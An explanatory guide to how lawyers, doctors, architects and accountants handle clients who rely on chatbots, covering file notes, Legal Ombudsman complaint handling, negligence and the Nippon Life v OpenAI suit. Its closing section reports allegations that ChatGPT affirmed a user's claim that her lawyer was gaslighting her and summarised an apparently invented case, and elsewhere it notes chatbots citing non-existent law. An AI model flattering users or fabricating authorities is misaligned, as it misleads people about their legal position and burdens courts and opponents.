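Marcal redesigned the cinema without telling his clients, and the judge held him negligent for having no written brief and for not consulting them about so large a change. Boyes Turner adds that the judge thought it bad practice not to record the brief and later changes in writing, and that sample boards and Pinterest pictures are not enough.

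Marcal did keep notes, but the judge called his daybooks, notebooks and sketchbooks a "tumble drier of misinformation", as Simmons & Simmons' *Freeborn v De Almeida Marcal* (2019) reports. The judge accepted that Marcal honestly believed his recollections but still ruled against him. In RIBA's *The price of not providing a brief*, a commentator named Gwilliam says that without documents a court is likely to prefer the client's account to the architect's.

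Suppose a client swaps the specified windows for cheaper ones that a chatbot recommended, and the rooms are cold. Two years later, the client may sincerely remember the windows as the architect's idea. An email sent at the time would show who asked for the change: "You've asked us to change to the windows in the attached quotation. They save £6,000 but lose more heat, and the north bedroom will probably be cold in winter. Please confirm that you want us to change the drawings."

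### Writing the warning and the file note

A good warning tells the client what could go wrong, how likely it is, how serious the loss would be and when the choice becomes final. A lawyer can use a short calculation to warn the client with the £40,000 offer. If the client goes to trial and the court awards £60,000, she gets £20,000 more than the offer. If it awards only £40,000, she may have to pay the other side's later costs, say £15,000, and be left with £25,000. If those were the only possible results, she would need better than a 43% chance of the higher award to come out ahead on average by going to trial, before counting her own extra costs or the stress.

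The client learns more from these figures than from a letter saying that she proceeds "at her own risk". She can also use them to disagree sensibly, for example because she needs £60,000 to clear a debt and is willing to gamble for it. The Supreme Court said similarly in *Montgomery* that doctors don't fulfil their duty by "bombarding" patients with technical information or routinely demanding a signature. A client's own explanation of the decision is better evidence that they understood a warning than their signature on it, which proves only that they received it.

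The adviser should also keep a note of the conversation. MDDUS tells doctors to document their discussions about the decision and consent, and Beale & Co say that records made at the time usually carry more weight as evidence. CMS's *Construction PI*, which discusses the risk to architects and their insurers, explains that people put this off because writing down an agreement may not seem vital on the day, but problems arise when memories have faded.

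The judgment in *Ayinde* shows how a written record can protect someone from blame. A paralegal's name was on an email dismissing the fake cases as "cosmetic errors", and an earlier judge had criticised the law centre for it. Sharp's court cleared the paralegal completely because notes and emails from the time showed that her supervisor had told her to send the text, which Forey had drafted. In Al-Haroun's case, nobody had made a note of the barrister's advice, and the solicitor's side and the barrister disagreed about what it had been.

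A note for the £40,000 claim could be as short as this:

> I spoke to the client for 25 minutes at 3.10 pm on 14 May. She says her claim is worth £60,000, based on an answer ChatGPT gave her on 12 May. I have read her question and the answer, which assumes that she never goes back to work. I still value the claim at about £40,000, because her doctor expects her back at work within a year, but I agreed that £60,000 is possible if the doctor is wrong. I offered to arrange a second opinion from another firm, and she declined. The other side's £40,000 offer expires on 28 May. I warned her that if she rejects it and the court awards no more than that, she may have to pay about £15,000 of the other side's costs and keep only £25,000. I put her chance of £60,000 at about one in four. She wants to reject the offer. She said she does not believe that she will be able to return to work and would regret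 settling. I will reject it on 21 May unless she tells me otherwise. I emailed her this summary at 4 pm and asked her to correct any mistakes.

A doctor would record the medical risks instead of the costs, along with the alternatives discussed with the patient. An architect would attach the drawings from before and after the change. If the adviser refuses a step, the last entry should give the reason and what the client can do instead. The note should keep to what each person said. Remarks such as "client obsessed with ChatGPT" add nothing, and the client may one day read them.

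## Answering a complaint written with a chatbot

A client who is unhappy with a lawyer in England and Wales normally has to complain first to the lawyer's own firm, which must handle this "first-tier complaint" free of charge. If the answer doesn't satisfy the client, or none comes within eight weeks, the client can go to the Legal Ombudsman, an independent body that settles disputes about legal services for individuals and very small businesses. A court claim is usually the last resort. Chatbots can draft the documents for every stage.

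### The route of a complaint

A senior ombudsman reviews each new complaint and sends it to an early resolution team or an in-depth investigation. In an investigation, both sides submit evidence and an investigator gives them findings. If either side disagrees, an ombudsman may make a final decision. In the year to March 2026, 51% of the complaints the Legal Ombudsman resolved ended in early resolution and 22% needed an ombudsman's decision, according to its report for that year.

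The ombudsman explained in Counsel, the barristers' magazine, that it considers both the service and how the lawyer handled the complaint, and asks whether poor service is more likely than not. So a lawyer who did the legal work well can still lose if they replied to the complaint badly.

The ombudsman can order compensation of up to £50,000. If the client accepts its final decision, neither side can take the same matter to court, so a client with a larger loss should get advice before accepting. The time limit for a court claim keeps running during a complaint.

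In the other professions, the client also complains to the practice first, but the next step varies. The table shows the usual next step in England.

| Adviser | Next step after the practice | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Legal Ombudsman | Order compensation |
| Financial adviser | Financial Ombudsman Service | Order compensation |
| NHS doctor | Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman | Recommend a remedy |
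| Accountant | Professional body, if the accountant belongs to one | Mainly discipline the member |
| Architect | Architects Registration Board | Discipline the architect |

An accountant's or architect's client who wants money may therefore have to negotiate, use any mediation or adjudication the contract provides for, or sue. The first reply matters more in those professions because there is no ombudsman to consider the complaint before it goes to court.

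### The Legal Ombudsman's research

The Legal Ombudsman published a study, *AI and complaints: removing barriers, reinforcing divides?*, on October 1, 2026. According to Rose (2026), in *LeO*, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,196 adults for it. About 483 of them (22%) had made or considered a formal complaint about a regulated service in the past year, and about 260 of those (54%) had used an AI tool to help. Many of their complaints were presumably about banks or energy companies, since the question wasn't limited to lawyers.

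Some of the 260 had used AI to help decide whether to complain. Of these, 47% said it had influenced them not to complain, and 32% said it had influenced them to go ahead. This is surprising, given that chatbots tend to agree with their users.

The article doesn't say how many people were in the group. The gap of 15 percentage points has a margin of error of about 11 points if the group was all 260 people, and about 15 points if it was half of them. The survey is decent evidence that chatbots talk a lot of people out of complaining, but weaker evidence that they discourage more complaints than they encourage.

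The people chatbots discourage may also have had good grounds. The ombudsman acknowledged that it had "no insight into the nature of the guidance provided by AI". A client whose solicitor did lose the deeds isn't helped by a chatbot's opinion that the matter isn't worth pursuing. Firms see only the clients who go ahead, so a firm could be right that chatbots encouraged many of the complaints it receives even if chatbots reduce the total.

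The ombudsman also reviewed 200 of its own files, 100 picked at random from all areas of law and 100 from residential conveyancing, the legal work of buying and selling homes. Fifty-one per cent showed evidence of AI use. The signs included legal references or regulatory requirements that nobody could substantiate, excessive formatting such as bold text, and the lack of "a clear or practical resolution request".

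These signs are unreliable. Angry people also forgot to say what they wanted before chatbots existed, and a client who carefully edits a chatbot's draft may leave no trace of it. The sample also over-represents conveyancing, which probably accounts for about two thirds of the 200 files but only 36% of the complaints that the ombudsman accepts. So 51% is a rough estimate for complaints in general.

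The choice of signs also affects the ombudsman's finding of "a possible relationship" between heavier AI use and more harm to the resolution of a complaint. An invented regulation or a missing request makes any complaint harder to resolve, whoever wrote it. A reviewer who identifies AI by such mistakes will tend to find that AI causes trouble, and will miss tidy one-page letters written with a chatbot's help.

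### Whether AI explains the rise in complaints

The ombudsman received 14,259 complaints in 2025/26, 37% more than the year before. The figures by area of law are evidence against attributing the rise simply to chatbots, though they cover only the complaints that the ombudsman accepted, which rose by 1,209.

| Complaints accepted | 2024/25 | 2025/26 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Residential conveyancing | 2,153 | 3,039 | +41% |
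| Everything else | 5,050 | 5,373 | +6% |
| Total | 7,203 | 8,412 | +17% |

Conveyancing produced 886 of the extra complaints, or 73%. Elsewhere, the rise was modest and uneven. Complaints about immigration rose by 49% and employment by 37%, while those about family law rose by 2% and other property work fell by 13%. A landlord can use ChatGPT as easily as a homebuyer, so something else must have increased complaints about conveyancing. The Legal Ombudsman points to delays, poor communication and problems registering property after completion. A rush of purchases before stamp duty thresholds changed in April 2025 may also have contributed.

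Chatbots could still have made the conveyancing problem more visible. Many homebuyers are young, and young people are much more likely to use AI to complain. A buyer who would once have only grumbled about a late registration can now use a chatbot to write a formal complaint.

The larger unknown is why complaints received rose by 3,812, about 2,600 more than the rise in complaints accepted. Some of those 2,600 cases were waiting for assessment. Others may have come too early or fallen outside the ombudsman's remit. A chatbot could easily cause early complaints by sending clients to the ombudsman before the firm has had its eight weeks to respond. But 25% of clients said they had received no final response from the firm. Some of their complaints may also have been premature, though the ombudsman mostly blames firms for not following the rules.

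AI could explain the whole increase in complaints received only if 27% of the year's total would not have been made without it. If about half of all complaints involve AI, as the file review suggests, that is more than half of the AI-assisted ones, which seems too high. AI probably accounts for some of the rise, but how much can't be determined from the published figures.

The regulators of solicitors and barristers had seen similar increases, "with none able to identify why", according to Legal Futures' *Legal Ombudsman receives record number of complaints*. Hilborne (2026), in *Big spike in competence-related complaints to the SRA*, writes that reports to the Solicitors Regulation Authority about competence rose by 48% in a year to more than 4,000. Loc (2026), in *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*, reports that the Property Ombudsman, which mainly handles complaints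 about estate and letting agents, received over 50% more complaints in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. The Ombudsman does name AI as a cause, along with housing reform and greater awareness of consumers' rights, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

### How the ombudsman tells firms to respond

The Legal Ombudsman published its advice in July 2026 as part of a model procedure that it wants firms to adopt. Its *Data Subject Access Requests, complex complaints and AI* (2026) compares chatbots to the friend who used to help write a complaint letter. The steps below combine that guidance with the time limits in the draft procedure, which Legal Futures' *New approach to client complaints may be needed in age of AI* sets out.

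1. Read the whole complaint and acknowledge it within five working days.
2. If it asks for personal data, check whether the client meant to make a separate legal request.
3. Talk to the client, by phone, in person or by email, about what went wrong and what they want.
4. If the firm can agree to some or all of it, try to settle within a further ten days. Confirm in writing that the client regards the matter as resolved.
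5. Otherwise, agree a list of the issues with the client and investigate them. Answer each in turn, or group them if the list is very long and the groups are fair.
6. Send a full reply in plain language within eight weeks of the complaint.

In a three-month trial of the procedure, firms settled 57% of complaints at the early stage, in an average of seven days. Clients took only 3% of the 631 complaints to the ombudsman. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, objected that only ten providers took part and that nobody had described their size or type. Firms that volunteer for such a trial are also likely to handle complaints well already.

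### A request for personal data inside a complaint

Anyone can make a subject access request, which asks an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The organisation normally has a month to comply. The request needs no special wording, so a chatbot can add one to a complaint in a single line. The firm then has one deadline for the complaint and another for the request, and may have to search a year of emails even if the client only wanted £200 off the bill.

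In the ombudsman's first example, a barrister received a complaint from a client about poor service. In a bullet point under "Desired outcome", the client asked for a full copy of any personal information the barrister held about him and his case. The barrister's clerk rang to ask whether the client meant this as a separate request. The client asked what the difference was and, after the clerk explained it, decided to make the request. The barrister's chambers dealt with both the complaint and the request.

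If he had said he only wanted a few documents and a lower fee, the clerk could have agreed with him to treat everything as a complaint and recorded the conversation. But the firm shouldn't assume that such a request is accidental or press the client to drop it. A client who wants to see what the lawyer wrote about them is using the right for its proper purpose.

Vicki Bowles, an information lawyer, suggests that if the client won't talk, the firm can write to say what it thinks the client is asking for, give a reasonable date for corrections, and explain that it will otherwise proceed on that basis (Bowles, in *When AI writes the complaint*). The time limit pauses while the firm waits. A firm should do this only when it needs the clarification, because a client who has clearly asked for their data is entitled to it on time.

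Data protection law lets an organisation refuse a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive. Bowles points out that a request doesn't meet that test just because AI wrote it. A client who thinks a firm has mishandled a request has to complain to the Information Commissioner's Office, because the Legal Ombudsman won't consider the issue. The MJ reports that the Office is itself receiving more requests that appear to come from generative AI.

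### Forty-five allegations in 35 pages

In the second example, a client sent her law firm a 35-page complaint containing 45 allegations. She wanted the firm to waive all its fees and pay compensation. The firm's complaint handler thought early settlement was unrealistic and went straight to a full investigation.

He wrote to the client that her allegations fell into three groups: how long the work had taken, how well the firm had kept her informed, and what it had charged. He answered them under those headings in ten pages. She was still dissatisfied and went to the ombudsman, who dismissed the complaint because the firm had already made a reasonable offer. The ombudsman also found that the firm had handled the complaint reasonably, and waived the fee it charges firms for a case.

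Grouping worked here because the handler told the client what he was doing and answered the substance of her complaint. But allegation 31 may not fit any group. If the client alleges there that the firm sent her money to the wrong account, a paragraph about "communication" doesn't answer her. A handler can guard against this by numbering the allegations, listing the numbers under each heading so that the client can check that none is missing, and separately answering any that don't fit a heading.

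Knowing what the ombudsman usually awards also helps. In 2025/26, compensation for emotional effects averaged £429, refunds and reductions of fees averaged £3,520, and compensation for direct financial loss averaged £4,553. A client whose chatbot has told her to demand as much as possible may find these figures disappointing but useful. They also give a firm reason not to offer as little as £50 for six months of unanswered emails.

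### A hostile letter from a friendly client

In the ombudsman's third example, a client had been friendly throughout and paid his bills on time. At the end of the work, he sent a fierce letter that cited five parts of the lawyers' code of conduct and three cases, two of which didn't exist. He demanded a "full and thorough investigation into all aspects of the service".

The firm rang him and said it was sorry to hear he was unhappy. On the phone he was as mild as before. He wanted an apology for certain mistakes and a reduction in part of the last bill. The firm agreed, and the whole thing took an hour.

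The example illustrates the method but isn't evidence of how often it works. The idea behind it is sensible, because a lawyer can't tell much about how angry a client is from the tone of a chatbot's letter. Replying in the same tone may well make the client as angry as the letter sounded.

But a phone call won't suit everyone. Some clients use a chatbot because they struggle to explain themselves in English or find unplanned conversations difficult, and a surprise call from a lawyer takes that help away. It's better to send a short message first, saying what the firm would like to discuss and offering a call, a meeting or an exchange of emails. The client can then prepare or ask someone to join them.

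The firm can deal with the two invented cases in a sentence or so, such as "We couldn't find two of the decisions you mention, but you don't need them to complain that we took five weeks to answer your email." Bowles recommends correcting inaccuracies early, even if the client won't accept the correction, because this shows a regulator that the organisation tried to manage expectations. As in an ordinary meeting, the firm needs to correct only the errors that could affect the outcome.

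### The cost of answering

Suppose a client spends ten minutes generating a complaint and the firm spends eight hours answering every point. The firm has spent 48 times as long as the client, and at £200 an hour, its time is worth £1,600. If it groups the points and discusses them with the client instead, it spends two hours, worth £400.

The difference in time grows if the argument continues. The client can paste the firm's reply, which took eight hours to write, into the chatbot and have a rebuttal in another ten minutes. Three rounds take the client half an hour and the firm three working days.

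Trying the discussion first will probably save time, even if it often fails. When it fails, the firm still has to write the full reply, and the complaint takes ten hours instead of eight. The approach saves time on average if the discussion settles more than one complaint in four. At the trial's settlement rate of 57%, the average would be about five and a half hours, although 35-page complaints are presumably harder to settle than most.

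A firm's engagement letter can let it charge for reading a client's chatbot research, but the firm can't charge a client for answering their complaint, so the cost comes out of its profits or other clients' fees. Firms therefore have a reason to pay off weak complaints. Paying a client the £300 they ask for costs less than spending two hours on a reply, whether or not the firm did anything wrong.

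The ombudsman's case fees may add to that pressure. *Legal Ombudsman fee reforms risk widening the justice gap* (Legal Futures, 2026), a practitioner's article, argues that charging firms simply because a complaint moves through the process weakens the link between fees and fault, and could push firms to settle for commercial reasons. *'Polluter pays' means profession set to pay less for LeO* (Rose, 2026) explains that the ombudsman's budget will rise by 6.9% next year, but the general levy on lawyers will fall because the firms that clients complain about will pay more. Charging those firms more is fair when they are at fault, but when they aren't, the fee adds to the cost of answering a complaint that took the client ten minutes to write.

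Public bodies have the same problem on a larger scale. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* describes 84 cases in 11 countries in which public bodies or credible observers blamed AI for a surge in submissions such as information requests and court claims. These attributions don't prove that AI caused each surge. TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that UK councils and other authorities are facing more and longer complaints without extra money to handle them.

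The ten minutes also don't include the months that the client may have spent waiting for a reply to an ordinary email. Before chatbots, a client might need a weekend to write a complaint that a law firm, which writes letters for a living, could dismiss in 20 minutes. That effort discouraged some petty complaints and no doubt some justified ones.

### Whether these complaints are vexatious

The Law Society thinks the existing system may not cope with AI-assisted complaints. In its response to the ombudsman's draft procedure, it said these complaints are often longer and more complex, may contain inaccuracies, and lead to further challenges even when the firm deals with them properly. It also said that irrelevant material hides the client's real concerns, that such complaints "may often border on the vexatious", and that fewer of them may suit early resolution. The society described its evidence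 as anecdotal.

Practitioners tell similar stories. The conveyancing firm RG Law says homebuyers send long lists of AI-generated questions they don't fully understand, which causes extra work and delay (Loc, 2026, *AI-generated complaints adding delays to property transactions*). Peter Ambrose, the chief executive of The Partnership and Legalito, complains of "spurious and irrelevant case references" and a sharp rise in subject access requests. But New Law Journal's *The rise of the 'ChatGPT client' rattles the profession* (2026) also records his view that clients now spot risks that would previously have gone unnoticed. The complaints he describes run to three or four pages, which doesn't seem excessive for a house purchase that went wrong.

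The ombudsman replies that poor service ultimately drives complaints. It found evidence of poor service in 72% of the complaints it assessed in 2025/26, and unreasonable complaint handling in 46%. It doesn't make these assessments when a case settles quickly, so the figures can't be generalized to all complaints, but they do show that many of the clients who persisted had grounds to complain. Complaints about complaint handling rose by 84%, from 539 to 990. Firms may have got worse at replying, or chatbots may be routinely adding the allegation to clients' letters.

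Immigration complaints offer some support for the Law Society's view. The number accepted rose by 49%, while the share with evidence of poor service fell by eight percentage points to 70%, as one would expect if chatbots were encouraging weaker complaints. But the ombudsman assessed only about 56 immigration complaints, so the eight-point fall represents four or five cases.

The benefits to clients are easier to establish. In the Ipsos survey, three quarters of the people who used AI agreed that it helped them understand the complaints process and feel more confident about complaining. The ombudsman also found evidence that AI translation helped people overcome language barriers, and that AI improved access for neurodivergent people, such as those with autism or dyslexia. Rose's account gives no numbers for either group.

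Seventy per cent of people under 35 who made or considered a complaint used AI, compared with 16% of those over 55. People with more education and higher incomes also used it more. New Law Journal's *JUSTICE research finds AI chatbot chaos* (2026) adds that people who used a chatbot in a legal dispute were more likely to be male and employed, and more likely to seek further help from Citizens Advice or a legal advice charity.

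Chatbots therefore help some people who would otherwise struggle to complain, but many of their users could already complain effectively. A firm that replies most carefully to the most formidable letters will neglect a 78-year-old widow who writes three lines by hand. Her complaint may be the stronger one, and the firm should ask her what happened and what she wants, as it would any other client.

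The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, has a similarly mixed view. Harris (2026), in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*, writes that AI can help vulnerable people describe complicated experiences and help the service identify the main issue in a case faster. It can also produce fictitious laws and past decisions, and misquote rules. In a small sample, up to a third of the replies to the service's initial assessments appeared to be largely AI-written, and some took caseworkers a long time to check.

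In March 2026, Harris called this an emerging risk and "not yet a major operational issue" for the financial sector. The worst documents he describes came from claims management companies and lawyers, some of them charging consumers substantial fees. They had sent submissions of more than 200 pages in response to a six-page provisional decision.

"Vexatious" is the wrong word for most of these complaints. A vexatious complainant wants to cause trouble, whereas a client who sends a 35-page letter may just have asked a chatbot to be thorough. The Law Society's point about the cost is stronger. A firm can say that a complaint is too long to answer line by line, propose a shorter list of issues and still investigate the complaint properly.

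### If the client goes to court

Under the court rules for England and Wales, a client who sues must give "a concise statement of the nature of the claim" in the claim form and specify the remedy they want (Ministry of Justice's *Part 16*). According to the Ministry of Justice's *Statements of case*, each side sets out concisely the case it expects to prove at trial. If the claim is unclear, the other side can ask for further details, and a judge can order the client to provide them.

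The client must also sign a statement that the facts in the claim are true. Signing it without honestly believing it can be contempt of court. A client who has a chatbot draft the claim should therefore check every date and sum against the documents and delete anything they can't support.

This would eliminate most of the 45 allegations in the ombudsman's example. A court hearing a negligence claim mainly considers whether a mistake caused a loss. If the firm's delay made the client lose a £5,000 deposit, she can say so in a paragraph and attach the letter that set the deadline. Eleven unanswered emails may help prove the delay, but they are unlikely to win her much in damages by themselves. The ombudsman can compensate her for the upset they caused, so a client whose main grievance is how the firm treated her will often do better there than in court.

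## Who is liable for the loss

A client who sues an adviser usually claims negligence. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* explains that a person is liable if they owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and caused foreseeable harm by doing so. The client has to prove every part, and a chatbot can affect most of them.

### The parts of a negligence claim

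Suppose an accountant tells a bakery that it doesn't qualify for a tax allowance worth £20,000, and the deadline for claiming it passes.

1. Duty: the accountant had to take reasonable care, because the bakery had hired them to advise on its tax.
2. Breach: the accountant failed in that duty if a reasonably competent accountant would have known that the bakery qualified.
3. Causation: the mistake mattered only if the bakery would otherwise have claimed in time.
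4. Loss: the bakery is £20,000 worse off, and may owe interest too.

An adviser can be wrong without being negligent. Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* sets out the English test for professional negligence, which comes from two hospital cases, *Bolam* and *Bolitho*. Professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their profession accepts, as long as that body's opinion withstands logical analysis. The main exception is what a doctor must tell a patient about risks, which *Montgomery* governs.

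Causation is often the hardest part to prove. In *Perry v Raleys Solicitors* (2019), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that clients must prove what they would probably have done with proper advice. If the result also depended on someone else, such as a judge, the court values the lost chance. For example, if a lawyer misses the deadline for a £100,000 claim that the client would have brought and that had a 60% chance of success, the loss is about £60,000.

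### When the client rejects sound advice

A client who turns down sound advice and follows a wrong chatbot answer normally bears the loss. If the client with the £40,000 offer goes to trial and wins no more than that, she can't recover the extra costs from the lawyer who warned her about them.

The client's best argument would be that the warning was too vague to act on. A patient who stops taking a blood thinner after the doctor says only "I wouldn't do that" has not rejected a warning about strokes, because the doctor never gave one. The adviser also has to do the rest of the work properly. A lawyer who turns down a settlement offer on the client's instructions and then forgets to file the medical evidence is liable for the harm caused by that mistake, however unwise the client was to go to trial.

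A client's faith in a chatbot can help a careless adviser defend a claim. Suppose a lawyer never warned his client that she might have to pay the other side's costs. She has to prove that she would have settled if he had warned her. If she had typed "I'm going to trial whatever he says" into ChatGPT that week, a court may conclude that the warning would have made no difference.

### When the adviser adopts a wrong claim

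An adviser who passes on a chatbot's mistake as advice is responsible for it, even if the client supplied it. Cécile Perrault, a tax disputes lawyer, makes this point in the Law Society Gazette. The High Court took the same view of Al-Haroun's solicitor, though it was considering his duties to the court rather than compensation.

Perrault expects future negligence claims to involve subtler errors than invented cases, such as a clause that reads well but weakens the client's position, or a summary that leaves out an important qualification. That seems right, because an opponent can expose an invented case within days by looking it up, while a weak clause can go unnoticed for years until somebody relies on it.

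The fullest guidance on AI and negligence in England comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. Its July 2026 legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), covers only unintended harm. The statement doesn't bind courts, but the taskforce says English judges have directly adopted its earlier statements, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI*.

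The taskforce thinks professionals are probably negligent if they don't check what an AI system produces for them. It was discussing AI that professionals use themselves, but adopting a client's chatbot answer without checking it is much the same. The taskforce also considers a solicitor "highly likely" to breach their duty by putting a client's confidential information into an insecure AI system. A solicitor who checks the client's claim by pasting the whole file into a free chatbot could therefore be in breach even if the claim is correct.

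### When the adviser brushes aside a correct claim

A lawyer tells his client that the deadline to sue is June 3. She forwards a chatbot answer that gives May 3 and names the statute, but he dismisses it, citing his 20 years of experience. If the chatbot is right, its warning mainly makes the lawyer look worse. The client hardly needs it to prove negligence, because competent lawyers get deadlines right without such warnings.

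A client's chatbot claim matters more when the professional's original mistake was excusable. Suppose a doctor asks a patient what else she takes before prescribing a medicine, and she forgets to mention St John's wort, a herbal remedy that can stop some medicines from working. A week later, the patient messages the doctor that a chatbot has warned her about the combination. The doctor now knows a fact that a competent doctor would act on, so ignoring the message could be a breach of duty even though writing the prescription was not.

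In its statement, the taskforce also considers whether a professional can be negligent for failing to use AI at all. It concludes that they can, if a reasonable colleague with similar seniority and expertise would be expected to use it for the task. A court would look at guidance from the professional body and at expert evidence of what competent colleagues do. The taskforce sees this as the same question that arises for "any other tool available to a professional".

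A modest example for lawyers is a solicitor in the Business and Property Courts who never tells a client that an AI tool could help review a large volume of documents. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) describes a medical example, a radiologist who doesn't use an AI system that is effective at finding cancerous tumours. The radiologist might face criticism, especially if the decision doesn't withstand logical analysis.

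This doesn't mean advisers must defer to a client's chatbot. The radiologist's system does one task, and a hospital can test it. A client's chatbot has answered a question the adviser may not have seen, using facts that may be incomplete. Even if a chatbot is right more often than the average adviser, that is no particular reason to think it is right about this client. A court also has to judge what the adviser could reasonably have understood and done at the time.

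But a court could find a lawyer negligent for ignoring the May 3 deadline even if lawyers have no duty to use AI. Advisers already have to take reasonable notice of what clients tell them, whether it comes from a neighbour, a newspaper or a chatbot. A client's case will be strongest if the warning was specific, the possible loss was large, and a check would have taken a few minutes. It will be weak if the warning was one of 20 vague points and the adviser had answered the ones that seemed important.

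An adviser's written reason for rejecting a chatbot's claim could decide whether the adviser is liable. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explains that English courts treat a claimant's evidence more favourably when the defendant's breach has made something hard to prove. The taskforce suggests that this could apply to a professional who should have recorded a decision about whether an AI output was reliable and didn't. A court might extend that to an adviser who dismissed a client's chatbot warning and kept no note, but none appears to have ruled on such a case.

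### A comment outside the agreed work

Clients also show advisers chatbot answers about work the advisers haven't been hired to do. Replying with a casual "looks fine to me" can create a duty of care, as *Burgess v Lejonvarn* shows.

Peter and Lynn Burgess wanted to landscape their garden in London and thought a quote for the work was too high. Their friend Basia Lejonvarn, an architect, offered to help them do it for less. She found a contractor and helped manage the early work without charging, though she hoped to earn a fee for design work later. The Burgesses became unhappy with the quality and the cost, the friendship ended, and they sued her for about £265,000.

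In 2017, the Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge that Lejonvarn had no contract with the Burgesses but owed them a duty of care, because she had taken on professional work for them knowing they were relying on her skill. She didn't have to do any particular task and could have stopped helping, but she had to use reasonable skill in whatever she did.

The Burgesses still lost. At a second trial in 2018, the judge found that Lejonvarn had not been negligent. Her legal costs came to more than £700,000, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the Burgesses should pay costs on a basis more generous to her than usual from the point when they should have seen how weak their claim was.

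Suppose an architect is designing a kitchen, and the client shows her a chatbot's answer about removing a wall upstairs. She doesn't have to assess the answer, but if she says the wall isn't load-bearing, she has probably given professional advice, and the client may act on it right away. A brief comment at a party is less likely to create a duty than a considered email, because the client has less reason to rely on the comment.

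The engagement letter helps to define what the professional is responsible for. In *Minkin v Landsberg* (2015), a woman had already agreed a divorce settlement and hired a solicitor just to put it into proper form for the court. She later regretted the terms, but the Court of Appeal held that the solicitor had no duty to advise on whether they were a good bargain. The kitchen architect could rely on the same principle by replying, "I haven't checked this, and it isn't part of the work we've agreed. Please ask a structural engineer before anyone touches that wall."

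### When the client shares the blame

A court in England can reduce a client's damages for contributory negligence if the client's own carelessness contributed to the loss. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce as saying that contributory negligence "can reduce but not extinguish liability for harm". The reduction depends on how badly the client was at fault and how much that fault contributed to the loss.

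Suppose a company asks a chatbot whether it must charge VAT on its services to overseas customers. The chatbot answers that it needn't, but adds that this applies only to business customers. The director deletes that condition and forwards the rest to his accountant, who adopts it without checking. The company's customers are private individuals, so it owes £50,000 in VAT that it can't collect from them. If the court finds the company 40% responsible, it reduces the damages by £20,000, and the accountant pays £30,000.

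Without the deletion, the accountant would probably have to pay the full £50,000, because clients hire accountants to tell them whether an answer like the one the client forwarded is wrong. The taskforce's examples of user fault are ignoring an AI system's instructions or warnings and failing to step in when errors first appear. Mills & Reeve add that courts are less likely to blame people who use AI outside business, so a patient should generally fare better than the director.

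American states differ on how much a client's fault matters. The table shows the share of the loss that the client recovers.

| Where | Client 40% at fault | Client 60% at fault |
|---|---:|---:|
| England, California | 60% | 40% |
| Texas | 60% | Nothing |
| Maryland, Virginia | Nothing | Nothing |

In Maryland, therefore, the company could lose its whole claim because of the director's deletion. Advisers there have more reason than English ones to ask for a client's complete chatbot conversation once a dispute begins.

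### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

If the adviser is not at fault, whoever suffered the loss may try to recover it from the chatbot's maker. In the best-known case of this kind, the client's former opponent, Nippon Life (2026), sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago on March 4, 2026. No court has tested most of its allegations.

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance with Nippon through her employer. Nippon accepted her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in 2019, but stopped paying in November 2021 because it decided she no longer met the policy's definition of disabled. She sued, and the two sides settled on January 2, 2024. Nippon paid her a sum, and she gave up all claims connected with the policy. The court dismissed her case "with prejudice", which meant she couldn't bring it again.

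On January 3, 2025, Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer, Kevin Probst, that the settlement contained errors and omissions and that she wanted to challenge it. He replied four days later, denying this, reminding her that she had signed a release, and saying she could not reopen the case.

Nippon alleges that she uploaded Probst's reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was "gaslighting" her, meaning manipulating her into doubting her own judgement. ChatGPT allegedly answered that he was, because the reply invalidated her feelings and deflected responsibility. She then dismissed her lawyers. By Nippon's account, she asked about Probst's manner, and the answer did not address whether he was right about the release.

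On January 22, Dela Torre asked the court to reopen the case, in a motion that Nippon says ChatGPT drafted. She argued that her former lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had not known some of the terms. The judge refused on February 13, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

By Nippon's count, Dela Torre had followed that first motion with 21 more, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements. She also began a second lawsuit against two other companies and added Nippon to it in March 2025. In that case she filed 44 motions and similar documents, and 14 requests for the court to accept various facts as beyond dispute. When one of Nippon's lawyers needed more time after an accident, she asked the court to make him prove his injuries. She later accused him of forgery. Nippon says she used ChatGPT for all of it.

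One of her filings cited a 2013 federal decision in South Carolina called *Carr v. Gateway*. Nippon couldn't find the decision, but ChatGPT supplied a summary when Nippon asked about it. The Illinois Supreme Court decided a real *Carr v. Gateway*, about arbitration, in 2011, so ChatGPT may have attached a real name to an invented ruling.

Nippon makes three legal claims:

1. Interference with a contract. OpenAI allegedly knew about the settlement, because Dela Torre described it to ChatGPT, and intentionally induced her to break it.
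2. Abuse of process. OpenAI allegedly helped her to misuse the courts to harass Nippon.
3. Practising law without a licence. ChatGPT allegedly gave her legal advice and drafted her documents, although neither it nor OpenAI is licensed to practise law.

Nippon wants $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants an order to stop OpenAI practising law in Illinois.

OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the case. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as "a helpful tool and research aid". OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a person and has no legal skill, and that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use it. It said the judge in her own cases should deal with any bad arguments she made. It also said that ChatGPT can't have the knowledge or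 intent that interference and abuse of process require.

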